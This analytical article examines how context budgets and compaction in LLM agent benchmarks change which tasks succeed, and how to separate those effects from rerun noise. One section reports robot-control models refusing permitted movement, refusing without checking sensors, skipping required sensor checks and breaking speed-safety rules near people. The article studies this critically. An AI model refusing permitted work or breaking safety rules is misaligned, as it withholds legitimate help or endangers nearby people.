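Here too, small net changes hide dozens of flips, many of which may be noise. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B's median run lasted 15 turns. The summarizer doesn't act until a run reaches 31 turns, so it changed nothing in more than half of the runs, yet about 17% of all results flipped. Most of those flips are probably rerun noise, and the other models without thinking had similar or lower flip rates.

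Summarizing with the thinking version of Gemini, by contrast, lowered the average. It gained about 30 tasks and lost about 75, and the interval for the difference (−13.0 to −5.2 points) is well below zero.

The right setting also depends on the harness. In a smaller test on 50 tasks with OpenHands, masking outputs after ten turns performed much worse than summarizing. Masking caught up only when Lindenbauer and colleagues kept 58 turns. They suspect that OpenHands needs more turns because its history includes failed attempts, which SWE-agent removes.

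### Earlier and later compaction

Satish and colleagues found larger effects when they changed the threshold. With partial summaries under fixed headings, Qwen's success rate on the 25-task subset rose from 50.7% at 10,000 tokens to 60.0% at 15,000 and 73.3% at 20,000. With three attempts per task, those rates correspond to 38, 45 and 55 successes out of 75. Each task can gain at most three successes, so the gain of 17 between the lowest and highest thresholds means that at least six of the 25 tasks improved.

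Chance probably doesn't explain this gain. If a single rerun flips 13% to 25% of tasks, the difference in successful attempts between two sets of 75 has a standard deviation of about three to four, and the observed gain is 17. Every method the researchers tested at a depth of 0.5 also improved when they raised the threshold from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens. The average number of compactions per attempt fell from 4.85 to 1.15.

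Devstral's success rate stayed at 72% to 73% under the same method, with 54 or 55 successes at every threshold. Satish and colleagues take this as evidence that models respond differently to compaction. That may be right, but the two sweeps weren't equally wide. Both cover similar percentiles of peak context, so they affect a similar share of tasks, but Qwen's threshold doubled while Devstral's rose by only 41%, from 17,000 to 24,000 tokens.

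Some of the smaller comparisons look like noise. On the 15 Terminal-Bench tasks, Devstral succeeded in 17 of 45 attempts when partial free-form summaries removed 70% of the history, 10 when they removed 50% and 17 when they removed 30%, and there is no obvious reason for the middle setting to be the worst.

The task-level results at 20,000 tokens are also hard to distinguish from noise. Qwen solved 16 of the 25 tasks with its full history. Clearing at every step gained one task and lost two, and adding partial summaries with fixed headings gained three and lost two. The results therefore changed on three and five tasks, while rerunning with the full history would change about two to four by the estimate above. The large gain from raising the threshold is visible in the attempts, but these comparisons with the full history give little evidence about which tasks benefit from compaction.

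### Compaction makes success less repeatable

A budget can also affect a task by making the agent solve it less consistently. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, ran 168 AppWorld tasks twice per method with a compaction threshold of 4,096 tokens. They report the share of tasks solved in both runs and the share solved at least once. The difference between these shares is the rerun flip rate. Converted to tasks, the results for the model MiniMax-M3 include:

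| Method | Solved in both runs | Solved at least once | Flips between identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 130 | 158 | 28 (17%) |
| Truncation | 89 | 125 | 36 (21%) |
| Summary, OpenClaw prompt | 100 | 140 | 40 (24%) |
| Summary, Hermes prompt | 83 | 136 | 53 (32%) |

Min and colleagues adapted summary prompts from two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. With the OpenClaw prompt, the number of tasks solved in both runs fell by 30, while the number solved at least once fell by only 18. They conclude that compaction turns some reliably solved tasks into intermittently solved ones.

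The pattern is less clear for a second model, Kimi-K2.7-Code. With the same prompt, the number of tasks it solved at least once fell from 154 to 99, which means many tasks were nearly out of reach. But two runs can't distinguish a task the agent can't solve from one it sometimes solves. An agent that solves a task 30% of the time will fail it twice in a row about half the time.

Rerun noise depends on the context budget, so a researcher who measures it only with the full history will underestimate it for the compacted runs. The budget causes the extra noise, but which tasks fail will vary from one sweep to the next.

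Lost information can't fully explain the instability, because an AppWorld agent can usually query the simulated apps again. To see what else goes wrong, Min and colleagues restored the state of the apps at 590 compactions and let the agent continue for up to five actions, with and without the new summary. With the summary, the agent made on average about 0.11 more blocked or erroneous actions on the first step, and it later repeated more earlier calls. It seemed to lose track of where it was in the task.

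In *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, the same group (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) followed such continuations to the end of the task. They examined 197 compactions from 82 AppWorld runs, and for each one they ran nine continuations from the uncompacted history and nine from the summary. Compaction made the rest of the run longer in 151 cases, usually by five steps or fewer. It lowered the success rate in 47 cases, but by more than 50 percentage points in only 11. Chance alone would produce about three drops that large even if every continuation had a 50% chance of success, so most of the 11 are probably real.

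Of the 47 harmful compactions, 27 came from runs that still succeeded. A compaction can therefore make failure more likely without flipping the task's result, and a task can flip in one sweep but not in the next.

The researchers also set their budgets according to how much context the tasks needed. For AppWorld, they chose 4,096 tokens so that a task would trigger two or three compactions on average, while full-history prompts peaked at about 12,500 tokens. With simple truncation at this budget, GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 97.7% to 95.9% on the 57 easy tasks and from 69.8% to 18.5% on the 63 hard tasks. Easy tasks took about ten steps, so their histories probably seldom exceeded the budget by much.

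Min and colleagues removed most of the damage by rewriting the summarizer's prompt, using the harmful compactions they had found in training tasks. Of the 168 test tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 115 in all three runs with the original prompt, 134 with the new one, and 132 with the full history. The budget was the same with both prompts, so most of the tasks that looked sensitive to a small budget were sensitive to the original prompt.

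### Does the best policy depend on the task?

Satish and colleagues conclude that the best compaction policy varies by task, and recommend tailoring policies to tasks. This is plausible, since some tasks depend more than others on what a policy removes, but the differences in which tasks were solved under each policy in their data are weak evidence for it.

The paper also reports the result for an "oracle", which picks the best policy for each task after the fact. At the 20,000-token threshold, it solves 21 of the 25 tasks, five more than the full history. Picking the best result for each task would raise the score even if all the policies were identical. If the agent solves a task 30% of the time under every policy, any one policy has a 22% chance of succeeding in at least two of three runs, but the chance that at least one of 12 policies does so is about 95%. The oracle would then pick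 that policy as the best for the task, even though it is no better than the others.

Tailoring the policy to each task works only if the policy that performs best on a task does so again on new runs of that task. Satish and colleagues could test this by choosing each task's policy from one set of runs and scoring it on another.

The evidence is stronger for design choices that help on average. On SWE-bench, clearing tool results before summarizing under fixed headings raised the success rate by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen and 9.7 for both Devstral and GLM. Leaving recent messages out of the summary raised it by 6.7 points for Qwen, 8.7 for Devstral and 8.0 for GLM. Each gain is 20 to 29 extra successes per 300 attempts, and all six confidence intervals exclude zero.

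The missing control is three more full-history runs of Qwen on each of the 100 SWE-bench tasks. These 300 runs would add less than 1% to the study's total. If the new verdicts differed from the original ones on only five tasks, compaction would probably explain most of the 15 flips under clearing and summarizing. If they differed on 15, rerun noise could explain all the flips.

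## Budget sweeps that report only averages

Few sweeps report gains and losses the way Satish and colleagues did. When only averages are available, we can bound the number of flips and sometimes judge whether the best setting could have come first by chance, but we can't tell which tasks flipped or why.

### Document questions at 8,000 to 512,000 tokens

In November 2026, Devoto and colleagues published one of the widest sweeps, testing GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 on two benchmarks. OfficeQA Pro v2 has 90 questions about US federal receipts and expenditures, which the agent answers by searching a large collection of documents. MLE-bench Lite has 22 machine-learning competitions from Kaggle.

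Each model ran under two kinds of compaction. In harness-driven compaction, the harness summarizes the history once it fills 80% of the budget and keeps the initial instructions and the ten latest events word for word. In model-driven compaction, the model decides when to compact and which events to replace with a summary. It can retrieve the originals from an archive, sees how full its context is, and gets a warning near the limit.

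The table converts some of the published OfficeQA scores to questions and adds the bounds on flips from the first section.

| Comparison | Scores | Questions solved (of 90) | Fewest flips | Most flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi, harness-driven, 32K to 64K | 41% to 52% | 37 to 47 | 10 | 84 |
| Kimi, model-driven, 32K to 64K | 43% to 57% | 39 to 51 | 12 | 90 |
| Kimi at 32K, harness- to model-driven | 41% to 43% | 37 to 39 | 2 | 76 |
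| GPT at 32K, harness- to model-driven | 21% to 56% | 19 to 50 | 31 | 69 |

GPT's gain is too large to attribute to chance. Even if as many questions as possible had changed outcome, it would have gained 50 and lost 19, and the exact McNemar test would give a p-value below 0.001.

Whether harness-driven Kimi's gain is statistically significant depends on how many questions flipped, which is unpublished. The p-value for the larger budget would be 0.002 if only ten questions flipped, all of them gains, and about 0.33 if 84 flipped. The gain is significant at the 5% level only if 20 or fewer flipped. If these questions were as noisy as the hard coding tasks that Liu and Han reran, rerunning them without changing the budget would flip about 12. The similar rise under model-driven compaction makes chance a less likely explanation, but we don't know whether the same questions improved in both cases.

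These calculations treat each score as a single run, but the published scores are averages over several complete runs, and the paper doesn't report how many. If we compared every run at 32K with every run at 64K, the number of flips per pair would still average between about 10 and 84, though a single pair could fall outside that range. Averages also vary less than single-run scores, so the evidence for Kimi's gain may be stronger than the p-values suggest.

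### Several kinds of wrong answer

A run in this sweep can also count as a wrong answer if it ended because a request was still too long after the harness dropped the oldest events. Devoto and colleagues acknowledge that dropping events this way can affect scores.

It may do so often at the smallest budgets, because the harness always keeps the ten latest events, which can include long documents. In a side experiment with a smaller model on similar questions, the unchanged text after an edit averaged about 10,000 tokens, more than an entire request at the 8,000-token budget. The averages therefore don't show whether GPT's jump from 21% to 56% came from better answers, fewer runs that ended in errors, or both.

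The warnings may also have caused some of Opus's errors by prompting it to answer before it had read enough. It usually responded to the warning at 64,000 tokens by giving an answer, and it compacted its own context in only 4% of tasks, compared with 42% to 53% for the other models. At small budgets, it scored lower than when the harness compacted its context. A gentler warning might fix the premature answers, whereas an agent that loses a figure from a document needs a better summary.

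A model can also score lower if it compacts while it still has plenty of room. Without the instruction to wait until 85%, Kimi and DeepSeek compacted much earlier, and at budgets of 128,000 tokens and above they scored about 8 points (roughly seven questions) lower than under harness-driven compaction. Opus also compacted early without the instruction, at a median of 16% of the 128,000-token budget, but its accuracy didn't change by a similar amount.

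We can't count flips for the Kaggle competitions because the score is the agent's average percentile on the leaderboards, with a missing submission counted as zero. If an agent that ranked at the 88th percentile in one competition failed to submit, its average over the 22 competitions would drop by 4 points. Small declines in all 22 could lower the average by the same amount. The two kinds of compaction differed little on this benchmark except at the tightest budgets, probably because the tasks need less context.

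### Is the best setting really the best?

Smaller sweeps often end with a preferred setting. When three settings are equally good, one of them will still usually have the highest score.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CarryOn*, tested a context manager that gives the model short notes on its progress together with selected excerpts from its history. They limited the notes to 64, 128 or 256 tokens (counted as words and punctuation marks) and ran Claude Sonnet 5 once at each setting on the 168 standard AppWorld tasks:

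| Limit on notes | Tasks solved | Times the harness cut the notes | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 130 | 284 | 3,163 |
| 128 | 134 | 48 | 3,098 |
| 256 | 131 | 8 | 3,001 |

The best setting leads by three or four tasks, which chance could easily produce. Reruns of other agents on the same tasks flipped 15% to 17% of results. At that rate, the best and worst of three identical runs would differ by about six tasks on average, more than the four seen here. Even if only 7% of Claude's results flipped, we would expect a spread of about four tasks.

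The limits also cut little from the notes. At 128 tokens the harness shortened the notes 48 times, so on at most 48 tasks, and at 256 tokens it shortened them on at most eight. The 64-token limit applied more often, but its effect was partly offset because, after cutting the notes, the harness shows the model its two latest interactions in full instead of one.

Having notes at all seems to matter. Without them the agent solved 111 tasks, 23 fewer than at the default of 128 tokens. That difference is significant no matter how many tasks flipped in each direction, with a p-value of at most about 0.02.

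In *PatchBoard*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) split a task among several model-driven workers that share a structured record, and each worker sees a limited view of it. They tested views of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 characters on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The smallest view did best, because larger views raised the cost per solved task without increasing success. They suggest that the extra text distracts the workers.

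If all three budgets were equally good, the smallest would come first one time in three by chance. In the main experiment, the agent played 126 games five times each and succeeded in 84.6% of the 630 episodes. In a sweep of that size, two equally good settings would typically differ by up to 2 percentage points, so a lead of a point or two would be weak evidence that the smallest budget is better. A separate test supports selective views more directly, because removing them caused one of the largest drops in success of any change to the system.

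The smallest budget may not have cut much either. In the one episode for which Zhang and colleagues break down the cost, the views, format instructions and related overhead took about 600 tokens, or roughly 2,400 characters spread over many model calls. If that figure includes everything the budget limits, even a 1,000-character cap would have removed little. But the higher cost at larger budgets suggests that the extra room did let more text through.

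### A default that wins every comparison

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, limited the number of records from earlier tasks that an agent can retrieve for a new one. They ran the model Qwen3-Coder-Next with three random seeds per setting on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online store:

| Records retrieved | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0% | 46.0% |
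| 5 (default) | 96.0% | 54.0% |
| 10 | 91.3% | 48.7% |

The default's standard deviation across three seeds was 1.4 points on ALFWorld and 2.0 on WebShop. If the other settings varied as much, the default's lead of about 5 points over the next-best setting would be three to four standard errors on each benchmark. That makes chance seem an unlikely explanation, but three seeds are too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably.

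It is also unclear how many tasks the percentages cover. The paper describes a held-out set of 134 ALFWorld tasks, which would make 402 attempts over three seeds, but no whole number of successes out of 402 rounds to 86.0% (345 is 85.8% and 346 is 86.1%). All three ALFWorld rates are consistent with 50 tasks per seed. If the paper used 50, the lead over ten records is seven successes in 150 attempts.

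A bigger concern is that the default also did best in the study's other sensitivity tests. These varied how many past outcomes the agent consults when deciding how to use its records, how quickly it discounts old outcomes, and how heavily it penalizes extra model calls. Leaving out the penalty test, Wang and colleagues report rates for eight alternatives to the default, including the two in the table. These rates range from 86.0% to 92.0% on ALFWorld and from 44.7% to 50.0% on WebShop. On each benchmark, they average 6 to 7 points below the default.

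It would be surprising if several unrelated settings all worked best at exactly their defaults. Some of the changes are also small. For example, the default discount leaves an outcome 50 attempts older than the newest one with 90% of its weight, yet removing the discount lowered the ALFWorld score by 7.3 points, which is more than the loss from doubling the number of records.

Every test compares its alternatives with the same default configuration, so the alternatives would all look worse if the default scored high by chance or if the researchers chose it because it scored well on these tasks. Retrieving one record is probably still worse than retrieving five, because the gap is 8 to 10 points. To tell whether five is better than ten, the researchers would need to run the default again with new seeds.

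### One question out of ten

Rao and Jaggi (2026), in *BUDGETBENCH*, propose a standard way of testing memory methods at fixed token budgets. They compare results question by question, and for several pilot studies they report the paired difference from the full context with a 95% confidence interval.

In a ten-question pilot by Rao and Jaggi, a prompt cut to 2,000 or 8,000 tokens scored 0.10 higher than the full context, a difference of one question, with an interval of 0.00 to 0.30. They calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing ten questions from the original ten, with repeats allowed. If one question favored the shorter prompt and none favored the full context, that question would appear between zero and three times in most draws, which matches the reported interval. The exact McNemar p-value for one disagreement is 1. Rao and Jaggi treat the pilot as a check on their software, not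 as a ranking of methods.

A larger pilot used 50 multiple-choice questions and a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, running locally at temperature zero. Using the formula from the previous section, we can estimate the flips from its intervals. The table converts the published differences to questions:

| Prompt compared with full context | Net change | 95% interval | Estimated flips |
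|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation, 2K | +1 | −5 to +7 | 9 |
| Truncation, 8K | −3 | −7 to +1 | 5 |
| Retrieval, 2K | −4 | −9 to 0 | 6 |
| Retrieval, 8K | +1 | −4 to +6 | 7 |
| Retrieval, 32K | 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 |

Truncating the prompt to 2,000 tokens changed the total by one question but flipped about nine results. The last row controls for rerun noise. Every full prompt fit within 32,000 tokens, so retrieval at that budget left nothing out, and no result changed. The flips at smaller budgets therefore probably come from the changed prompts.

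Many of these flips may be one guess replacing another, so they don't show that the model lost or gained useful information. Each question has four options, and the model answered only 32% correctly with the full context, compared with 25% for random guessing.

A stronger Qwen model with 30 billion parameters gave a clearer result on 50 questions chosen by the same rule, each run twice per setting. Truncation to 8,000 tokens lowered its accuracy from 53% to 33% (the interval for the difference is −34 to −7 points), so at least ten questions must have had worse results. The smaller model lost only three questions at the same budget, perhaps because it made little use of the full context.

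### Fewer refusals and more safety violations

A budget can improve one average while worsening another. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) tested language models that choose actions for a humanoid robot. Each session has 100 scripted commands with simulated sensor readings. The model must follow five safety rules, such as moving at no more than 30% speed when a person is within a meter and stopping when the person is within half a meter.

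The researchers ran each model for five sessions with the full conversation and five with a context budget. The budget keeps the 20 latest messages, summarizes older ones and limits each request to roughly 4,000 to 6,000 tokens. The safety rules always stay in the prompt.

With the budget, GPT-4o-mini's average number of behavioral issues fell from 78.6 to 45.8 per session. These are procedural faults that don't themselves break a safety rule. Safety violations rose from 3.8 to 7.2 per session:

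| Context | Violations in each of five sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 0, 6, 0, 13, 0 | 19 |
| With budget | 8, 9, 2, 7, 10 | 36 |

Five sessions per condition give only weak support for the rise. With the full conversation, the same script produced anywhere from zero to 13 violations. There are 252 ways to divide these ten sessions into two groups of five, and 82 of them give a difference at least as large as the observed one, so the p-value is about 0.33. All five sessions with the budget had at least one violation, compared with two of the five without it. This is more suggestive, but a split that uneven would still occur by chance about one time in six.

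The rise also didn't recur when Bajrami and colleagues repeated the experiment in a physics simulation. Violations fell from 34 in five sessions without the budget to 29 in five sessions with it. The two experiments combined had 53 violations without the budget and 65 with it.

The evidence that the kind of violation changed is stronger. In the first experiment, speeding violations rose from 6 to about 26, while all other violations fell from 13 to about 10. In the simulation, violations with the budget were also concentrated in speeding.

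The fall in behavioral issues also looks more reliable, because it occurred in the other two cloud models as well, from 30.8 to 13.2 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 40.6 to 22.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the total combines three kinds of fault, and for GPT-4o-mini one of them became more common:

| Average per session, GPT-4o-mini | Full conversation | With budget |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing without checking any sensor | 40.2 | 1.8 |
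| Refusing to move when slow movement was allowed | 20.0 | 15.2 |
| Skipping a required sensor check | 18.4 | 28.8 |

Bajrami and colleagues conclude that the budget made the model more diligent but worsened its judgment. The skipped checks complicate the claim about diligence, and the drop in refusals offers another explanation for the apparent decline in judgment. GPT-4o-mini made about 38 fewer outright refusals per session, and because the robot can't exceed the speed limit when it refuses to move, the model had more chances to break the rule even if its judgment was no worse. Every session used the same 100 commands, so checking the session logs for whether the new violations came on commands the model had previously refused could help test this explanation.

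## Telling a few sensitive tasks from broad fragility

Researchers need repeated runs of the same tasks to tell whether a smaller context budget makes an agent fail a few tasks or makes it slightly less reliable on many. Few sweeps include enough runs per task to show the difference.

### What the existing sweeps provide

The table below compares the main cases and two new ones. In *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026), the developers of a compaction tool ran 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice with the tool and twice without. In *ToolBottleneckBench*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave agents either 8 or 128 tool descriptions to choose from and capped each model response at 1,024 tokens.

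| Case | What varied | Tasks | Runs per task and setting | Flips | Did the budget bind? | Rerun noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Memory limits in characters and entries | 30 | 1 | 2 tasks over five settings | Mostly not, except for corrective memory | Not measured |
| Lewis | Window of 20,480 or 262,144 tokens | 169 | 1 | 59–145 when stopping, 29–165 when shortening | Yes, in 83% of shortening runs at the small window | Measured on 15 tasks only |
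| Satish and colleagues (Qwen) | Compaction policy | 100 | 3 | 15–17 for three policies | Yes, in most runs by design | No second set of full-history runs |
| Min and colleagues (MiniMax-M3) | Full history or OpenClaw summary | 168 | 2 | 24–72 on average | Yes, two or three times per task | 17% and 24% |
| Devoto and colleagues (Kimi K3) | Window of 32,000 or 64,000 tokens | 90 | Several, number unpublished | 10–84 | On some tasks | Not reported |
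| *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* | With or without compaction | 100 | 2 | 30 of 102 pairs of long sessions | Analyzed separately where it could | Two runs per task |
| Xu and colleagues | 8 or 128 tool descriptions | 36 families | 1 | 573 of 3,024 pairs | Yes, in 14% of runs with 128 descriptions | 8–18% |

Across these cases, more tasks tend to flip when the budget cuts something from more of them. Two of 30 flipped under Sun's memory limits, while at least 35% flipped at Lewis's smallest window when the harness stopped runs that had filled it. *CliffCompaction* (2026), a study of another compaction method, shows a similar trend in its averages. GLM 5.1 solved 71.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with its full context, about 69% at moderate compaction thresholds and 65.1% at 8,000 tokens.

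The same context budget can affect models differently. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested three models on long research and programming tasks. Changing the compaction threshold made no measurable difference to the two models with million-token windows. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, did worse at lower thresholds on one benchmark and, less clearly, on another. In *You don't need long context* (2026), compaction raised Claude Opus 4.5's average on Terminal-Bench at every limit tested, by up to 5.6 points.

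The shares of flipped tasks in the table aren't comparable with one another, because Lewis chose tasks that need a lot of context and Satish chose thresholds that most runs would exceed. No row is known to have more than three runs per task at a setting. That is enough to detect a change in the average and sometimes to put bounds on how many tasks flipped, but rarely enough to classify individual tasks.

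### Two benchmarks with the same average and the same flips

Suppose a benchmark has 30 tasks and an agent solves each one 95% of the time at the default budget. In world A, a smaller budget lowers the success rate to 20% on two tasks and doesn't change it on the other 28. In world B, it lowers the success rate to 90% on all 30.

| | Default budget | Smaller budget, world A | Smaller budget, world B |
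|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, tasks 1 and 2 | 95% | 20% | 90% |
| Success rate, tasks 3 to 30 | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Average | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| Expected flips from one default run | 2.85 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Expected successes in 20 runs, tasks 1 and 2 | 19 each | 4 each | 18 each |
| Expected successes in 600 runs, all tasks | 570 | 540 | 540 |

The two worlds produce the same expected number of flips, and this is no accident of the numbers. Let a task succeed with probability *p* at the default budget and *q* at the smaller one. Extending the rerun formula to two different probabilities gives

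chance of a flip = *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* + (1 − 2*p*)*q*.

If *p* is the same for every task, the only thing that varies from task to task is *q*, and it enters the formula in a straight line. Adding up over *n* tasks gives

expected flips = *n* × (*p* + (1 − 2*p*) × average *q*).

The formula depends only on the average of *q*, however the drop is distributed. Here it gives 30 × (0.95 − 0.9 × 0.90) = 4.2 in both worlds, and 30 × (0.95 − 0.9 × 0.95) = 2.85 if the budget has no effect. Counting losses and gains separately doesn't distinguish the two worlds either, because both have 2.85 expected losses and 1.35 expected gains.

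A single sweep could hardly detect the effect, let alone its pattern across tasks. Even with no budget effect, four or more tasks would flip in about a third of sweeps. In world A, the two sensitive tasks contribute only 1.5 of the 4.2 expected flips, so most of the tasks on the published list would be there by chance.

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so the number of flips depends on which tasks the drop affects. Lowering a task's success rate from *p* to *p* − *d* changes its chance of flipping by *d*(2*p* − 1). A drop adds almost *d* to that chance if the agent nearly always solves the task, adds nothing if it solves the task 50% of the time, and makes a flip less likely if it solves the task 30% of the time. A list of flips can therefore miss large drops on tasks of medium difficulty.

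Twenty runs of each task at each budget are enough to tell the two worlds apart. In world A, tasks 1 and 2 each fall from about 19 successes to about 4. Fisher's exact test, which compares two success counts, gives each drop a p-value of about two in a million. In world B, the typical task falls from 19 successes to 18, and the lowest count among the 30 tasks is most often 15. No single task stands out, but the pooled total falls from about 570 of 600 to 540, a gap of 3.3 standard errors. The pooled total falls just as far in world A, so evidence for broad fragility must show both that the total dropped and that a few tasks don't account for the drop.

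### A procedure that needs fewer runs

Running everything 20 times takes 1,200 runs. If the agent solves most tasks at the default budget, a two-stage design can find strongly affected tasks with fewer:

1. Confirm from the logs that the smaller budget cuts something and that the default doesn't.
2. Run the benchmark twice at the default budget and count the flips.
3. Run it once at the smaller budget and list the tasks that flip relative to the first default run.
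4. Rerun those tasks, and a random sample of the others, 20 times at each budget.
5. Test each rerun task using only the fresh runs, with a correction for the number of tests.
6. Fit a model in which the effect of the budget can vary by task.

In the 30-task example, running each task once at each of the two budgets takes 60 runs. If four tasks flip and the researcher reruns them and six others 20 times at each budget, that adds 10 × 2 × 20 = 400 runs, for a total of 460. The second default run in step 2 adds 30 more.

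Step 2 provides the baseline for the comparison, as in the harness study by Liu and Han. In a preliminary check without such a baseline, Lewis ran all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks with GPT-5.5 in two harnesses, and 12.4% of the outcomes differed. About as many outcomes have changed between unchanged reruns of other agents on this benchmark, so the 12.4% alone doesn't show a harness effect.

Reusing the runs that put a task on the list would exaggerate the budget's effect on it, just as rerunning only failed tasks makes any change look helpful. Fresh runs avoid this, and the correction in step 5 then has to cover only the ten tasks tested, not all 30.

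Holm's method is a common correction. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. With ten tests, if the agent succeeds at a task 19 times out of 20 at the default budget, it must fall to 10 or fewer successes for the task to pass the first comparison. World A's sensitive tasks would pass easily.

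The random sample of other tasks can catch sensitive tasks that didn't flip in the first sweep. In world A, each sensitive task has a 23% chance of being missed this way. With six extra tasks, the reruns include at least one of the two sensitive tasks about 97% of the time, and both about two-thirds of the time. The sample also represents the rest of the benchmark. If 26 tasks didn't flip and the researcher reruns six of them, each of the six should get a weight of 26/6, or about 4.3, in an estimate of the overall effect.

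Using fewer runs makes the drop harder to detect in world B. Ten tasks run 20 times each would have about 190 successes at the default budget and 180 at the smaller one, a gap of only 1.9 standard errors, which a test would miss about half the time. The shorter procedure is therefore good at finding a few badly affected tasks but weak at confirming a small drop across all tasks. The researcher should spread the remaining runs over the whole benchmark to confirm broad fragility.

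### Confirming that the budget binds

Some sweeps have recorded how often each budget ran out. In *ModHarness-RL* (2026), a study of trainable harnesses, a history budget of 1,024 tokens ran out on 30% to 42% of turns in a database task, and a budget of 8,192 never did. In a household simulation with longer episodes, the researchers raised the larger budget to 12,288 tokens so that it would hold the full history.

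In *Harness or Model?*, Mohsen Arjmandi lowered a harness's cap on tool output from 100,000 bytes to 30,000 on 12 tasks and saw no clear change in cost. But the logs kept only the first 2,000 characters of each tool result, so nobody can tell whether the lower cap ever cut anything. Arjmandi calls the test inconclusive and recommends logging every cut and the full length of every tool output.

The looser setting needs the same check, because runs can still hit a raised cap. Xu and colleagues first raised their cap on response length fourfold, to 4,096 tokens. For two models that had often hit the old cap, the harm from a long tool menu shrank by only 2 points. That was weak evidence that the cap hardly mattered, because 20% to 25% of those models' long-menu runs still hit the new one. When the cap was 16 times the original, six such models hit the new limit in at most 1.4% of long-menu runs,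 and the harm fell from 43.7 points to 2.7.

The timing of compaction also matters. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) limited a machine-learning agent's context to 64,000 tokens instead of a million. All 40 runs compacted their history, 9.5 times on average. Half of the runs earned a medal, typically after several compactions, but some earned it before the first one. Compaction can't have affected whether those early runs won a medal, although it could have affected later improvements.

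A context cut that comes before a failure may not have caused it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating and operating coding agents, makes this point about compaction and recommends paired repeats on the same tasks. The repeats show which tasks the budget probably affected, out of those the log shows it could have affected.

### A model in which the budget's effect varies by task

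Worlds A and B are extremes. In a third world, C, five tasks fall from 95% to 65% and the other 25 stay at 95%. The average is again 90%, and the expected number of flips is still 4.2. With 20 runs per task, each of the five would succeed about 13 times, which isn't low enough for most of them to show a significant drop individually in a corrected test.

The spread of the results still separates C from B. If every task had a 90% success rate at the smaller budget, the counts out of 20 would have a variance of 1.8. The expected variance is 6.6 in world C and 15.1 in world A. This comparison is simple because all tasks start out equally reliable. When they don't, a logistic model can separate a task's difficulty from its response to the budget.

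Logistic models work with the log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*). Let *x* be 0 at the default budget and 1 at the smaller one. For task *i*,

log-odds of success = *a* + *u*(*i*) + (*b* + *v*(*i*)) × *x*.

Here *a* is the typical log-odds at the default budget, and *u*(*i*) is how much easier or harder task *i* is than usual. The typical effect of the budget is *b*, and *v*(*i*) is how much its effect on task *i* differs from *b*. The standard deviation of *v* measures how unevenly the budget affects the tasks.

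In world B, every task shifts by −0.75 and the standard deviation of *v* is zero. In world A, 28 tasks don't shift and two shift by −4.3, so the average shift is −0.29 and the standard deviation is about 1.1. Standard software assumes *v* follows a bell curve, which fits world A badly. Researchers should also plot the estimate for each task, or fit a model with two groups of tasks, one affected and one not.

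A sweep with one run per task at each of two budgets doesn't provide enough information to estimate the model's five unknowns, which are *a*, *b*, the standard deviations of *u* and *v*, and the correlation between *u* and *v*. Such a sweep produces four counts: tasks solved at both budgets, at neither, at only the larger and at only the smaller. The counts must add up to the number of tasks, so only three can vary freely.

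The choice of scale also affects what counts as an even effect. A shift of −0.75 lowers a 95% task to 90%, a 50% task to 32% and a 5% task to 2.4%. In the model, this effect is perfectly even, although the 50% task lost nearly four times as many points as the 95% task. Reports should therefore give the change in percentage points for each task along with the standard deviation of *v*.

Leaving out *v* builds part of the answer into the model. *Protocol-Preserving Context Trimming for Agentic Workflows* (Gaggar, 2026) describes a logistic analysis of agents that kept between 15% and 100% of their history. The analysis gives each task its own baseline and lets the budget's effect differ between simple and complex workflows. But it applies the same effect to every task within a complexity class, so it can't show whether only a few tasks are sensitive. Gaggar reports that small budgets multiplied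 the odds of failure by nearly 11. However, the paper doesn't name the language models or give the number of tasks or runs, and the data are available only on request. Readers can't verify that the results come from real agent runs, so the figure is weak evidence.

### Measuring difficulty on separate runs

Researchers often want to explain sensitivity by task difficulty. But if they measure difficulty from the same runs they are comparing, chance alone creates a false link between the two. Suppose an agent solves every task 70% of the time at both budgets, and each task is run three times at the default. Tasks with three successes would look easy and would appear to lose 30 points on average at the smaller budget, while tasks with one success would look hard and would appear to gain 37.

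*ZEBRA* (Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, 2026), a study of spending limits, contains examples of both the right and the wrong approach. Its method, also called ZEBRA, divides a fixed amount of money among the four stages of a coding pipeline. The study compares two versions of this method with a baseline in which a language model divides the money directly. It tests them on 150 programming problems, with 15 runs per problem for each method and budget.

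An evaluation of ZEBRA sorted problems into easy, medium and hard by their average scores in 30 earlier runs without a spending limit, so luck in the compared runs couldn't move a problem from one group to another. At half the usual spending, the better version of ZEBRA led the baseline by 6.7 points on medium problems and 3.4 on hard ones, with no significant difference on easy ones.

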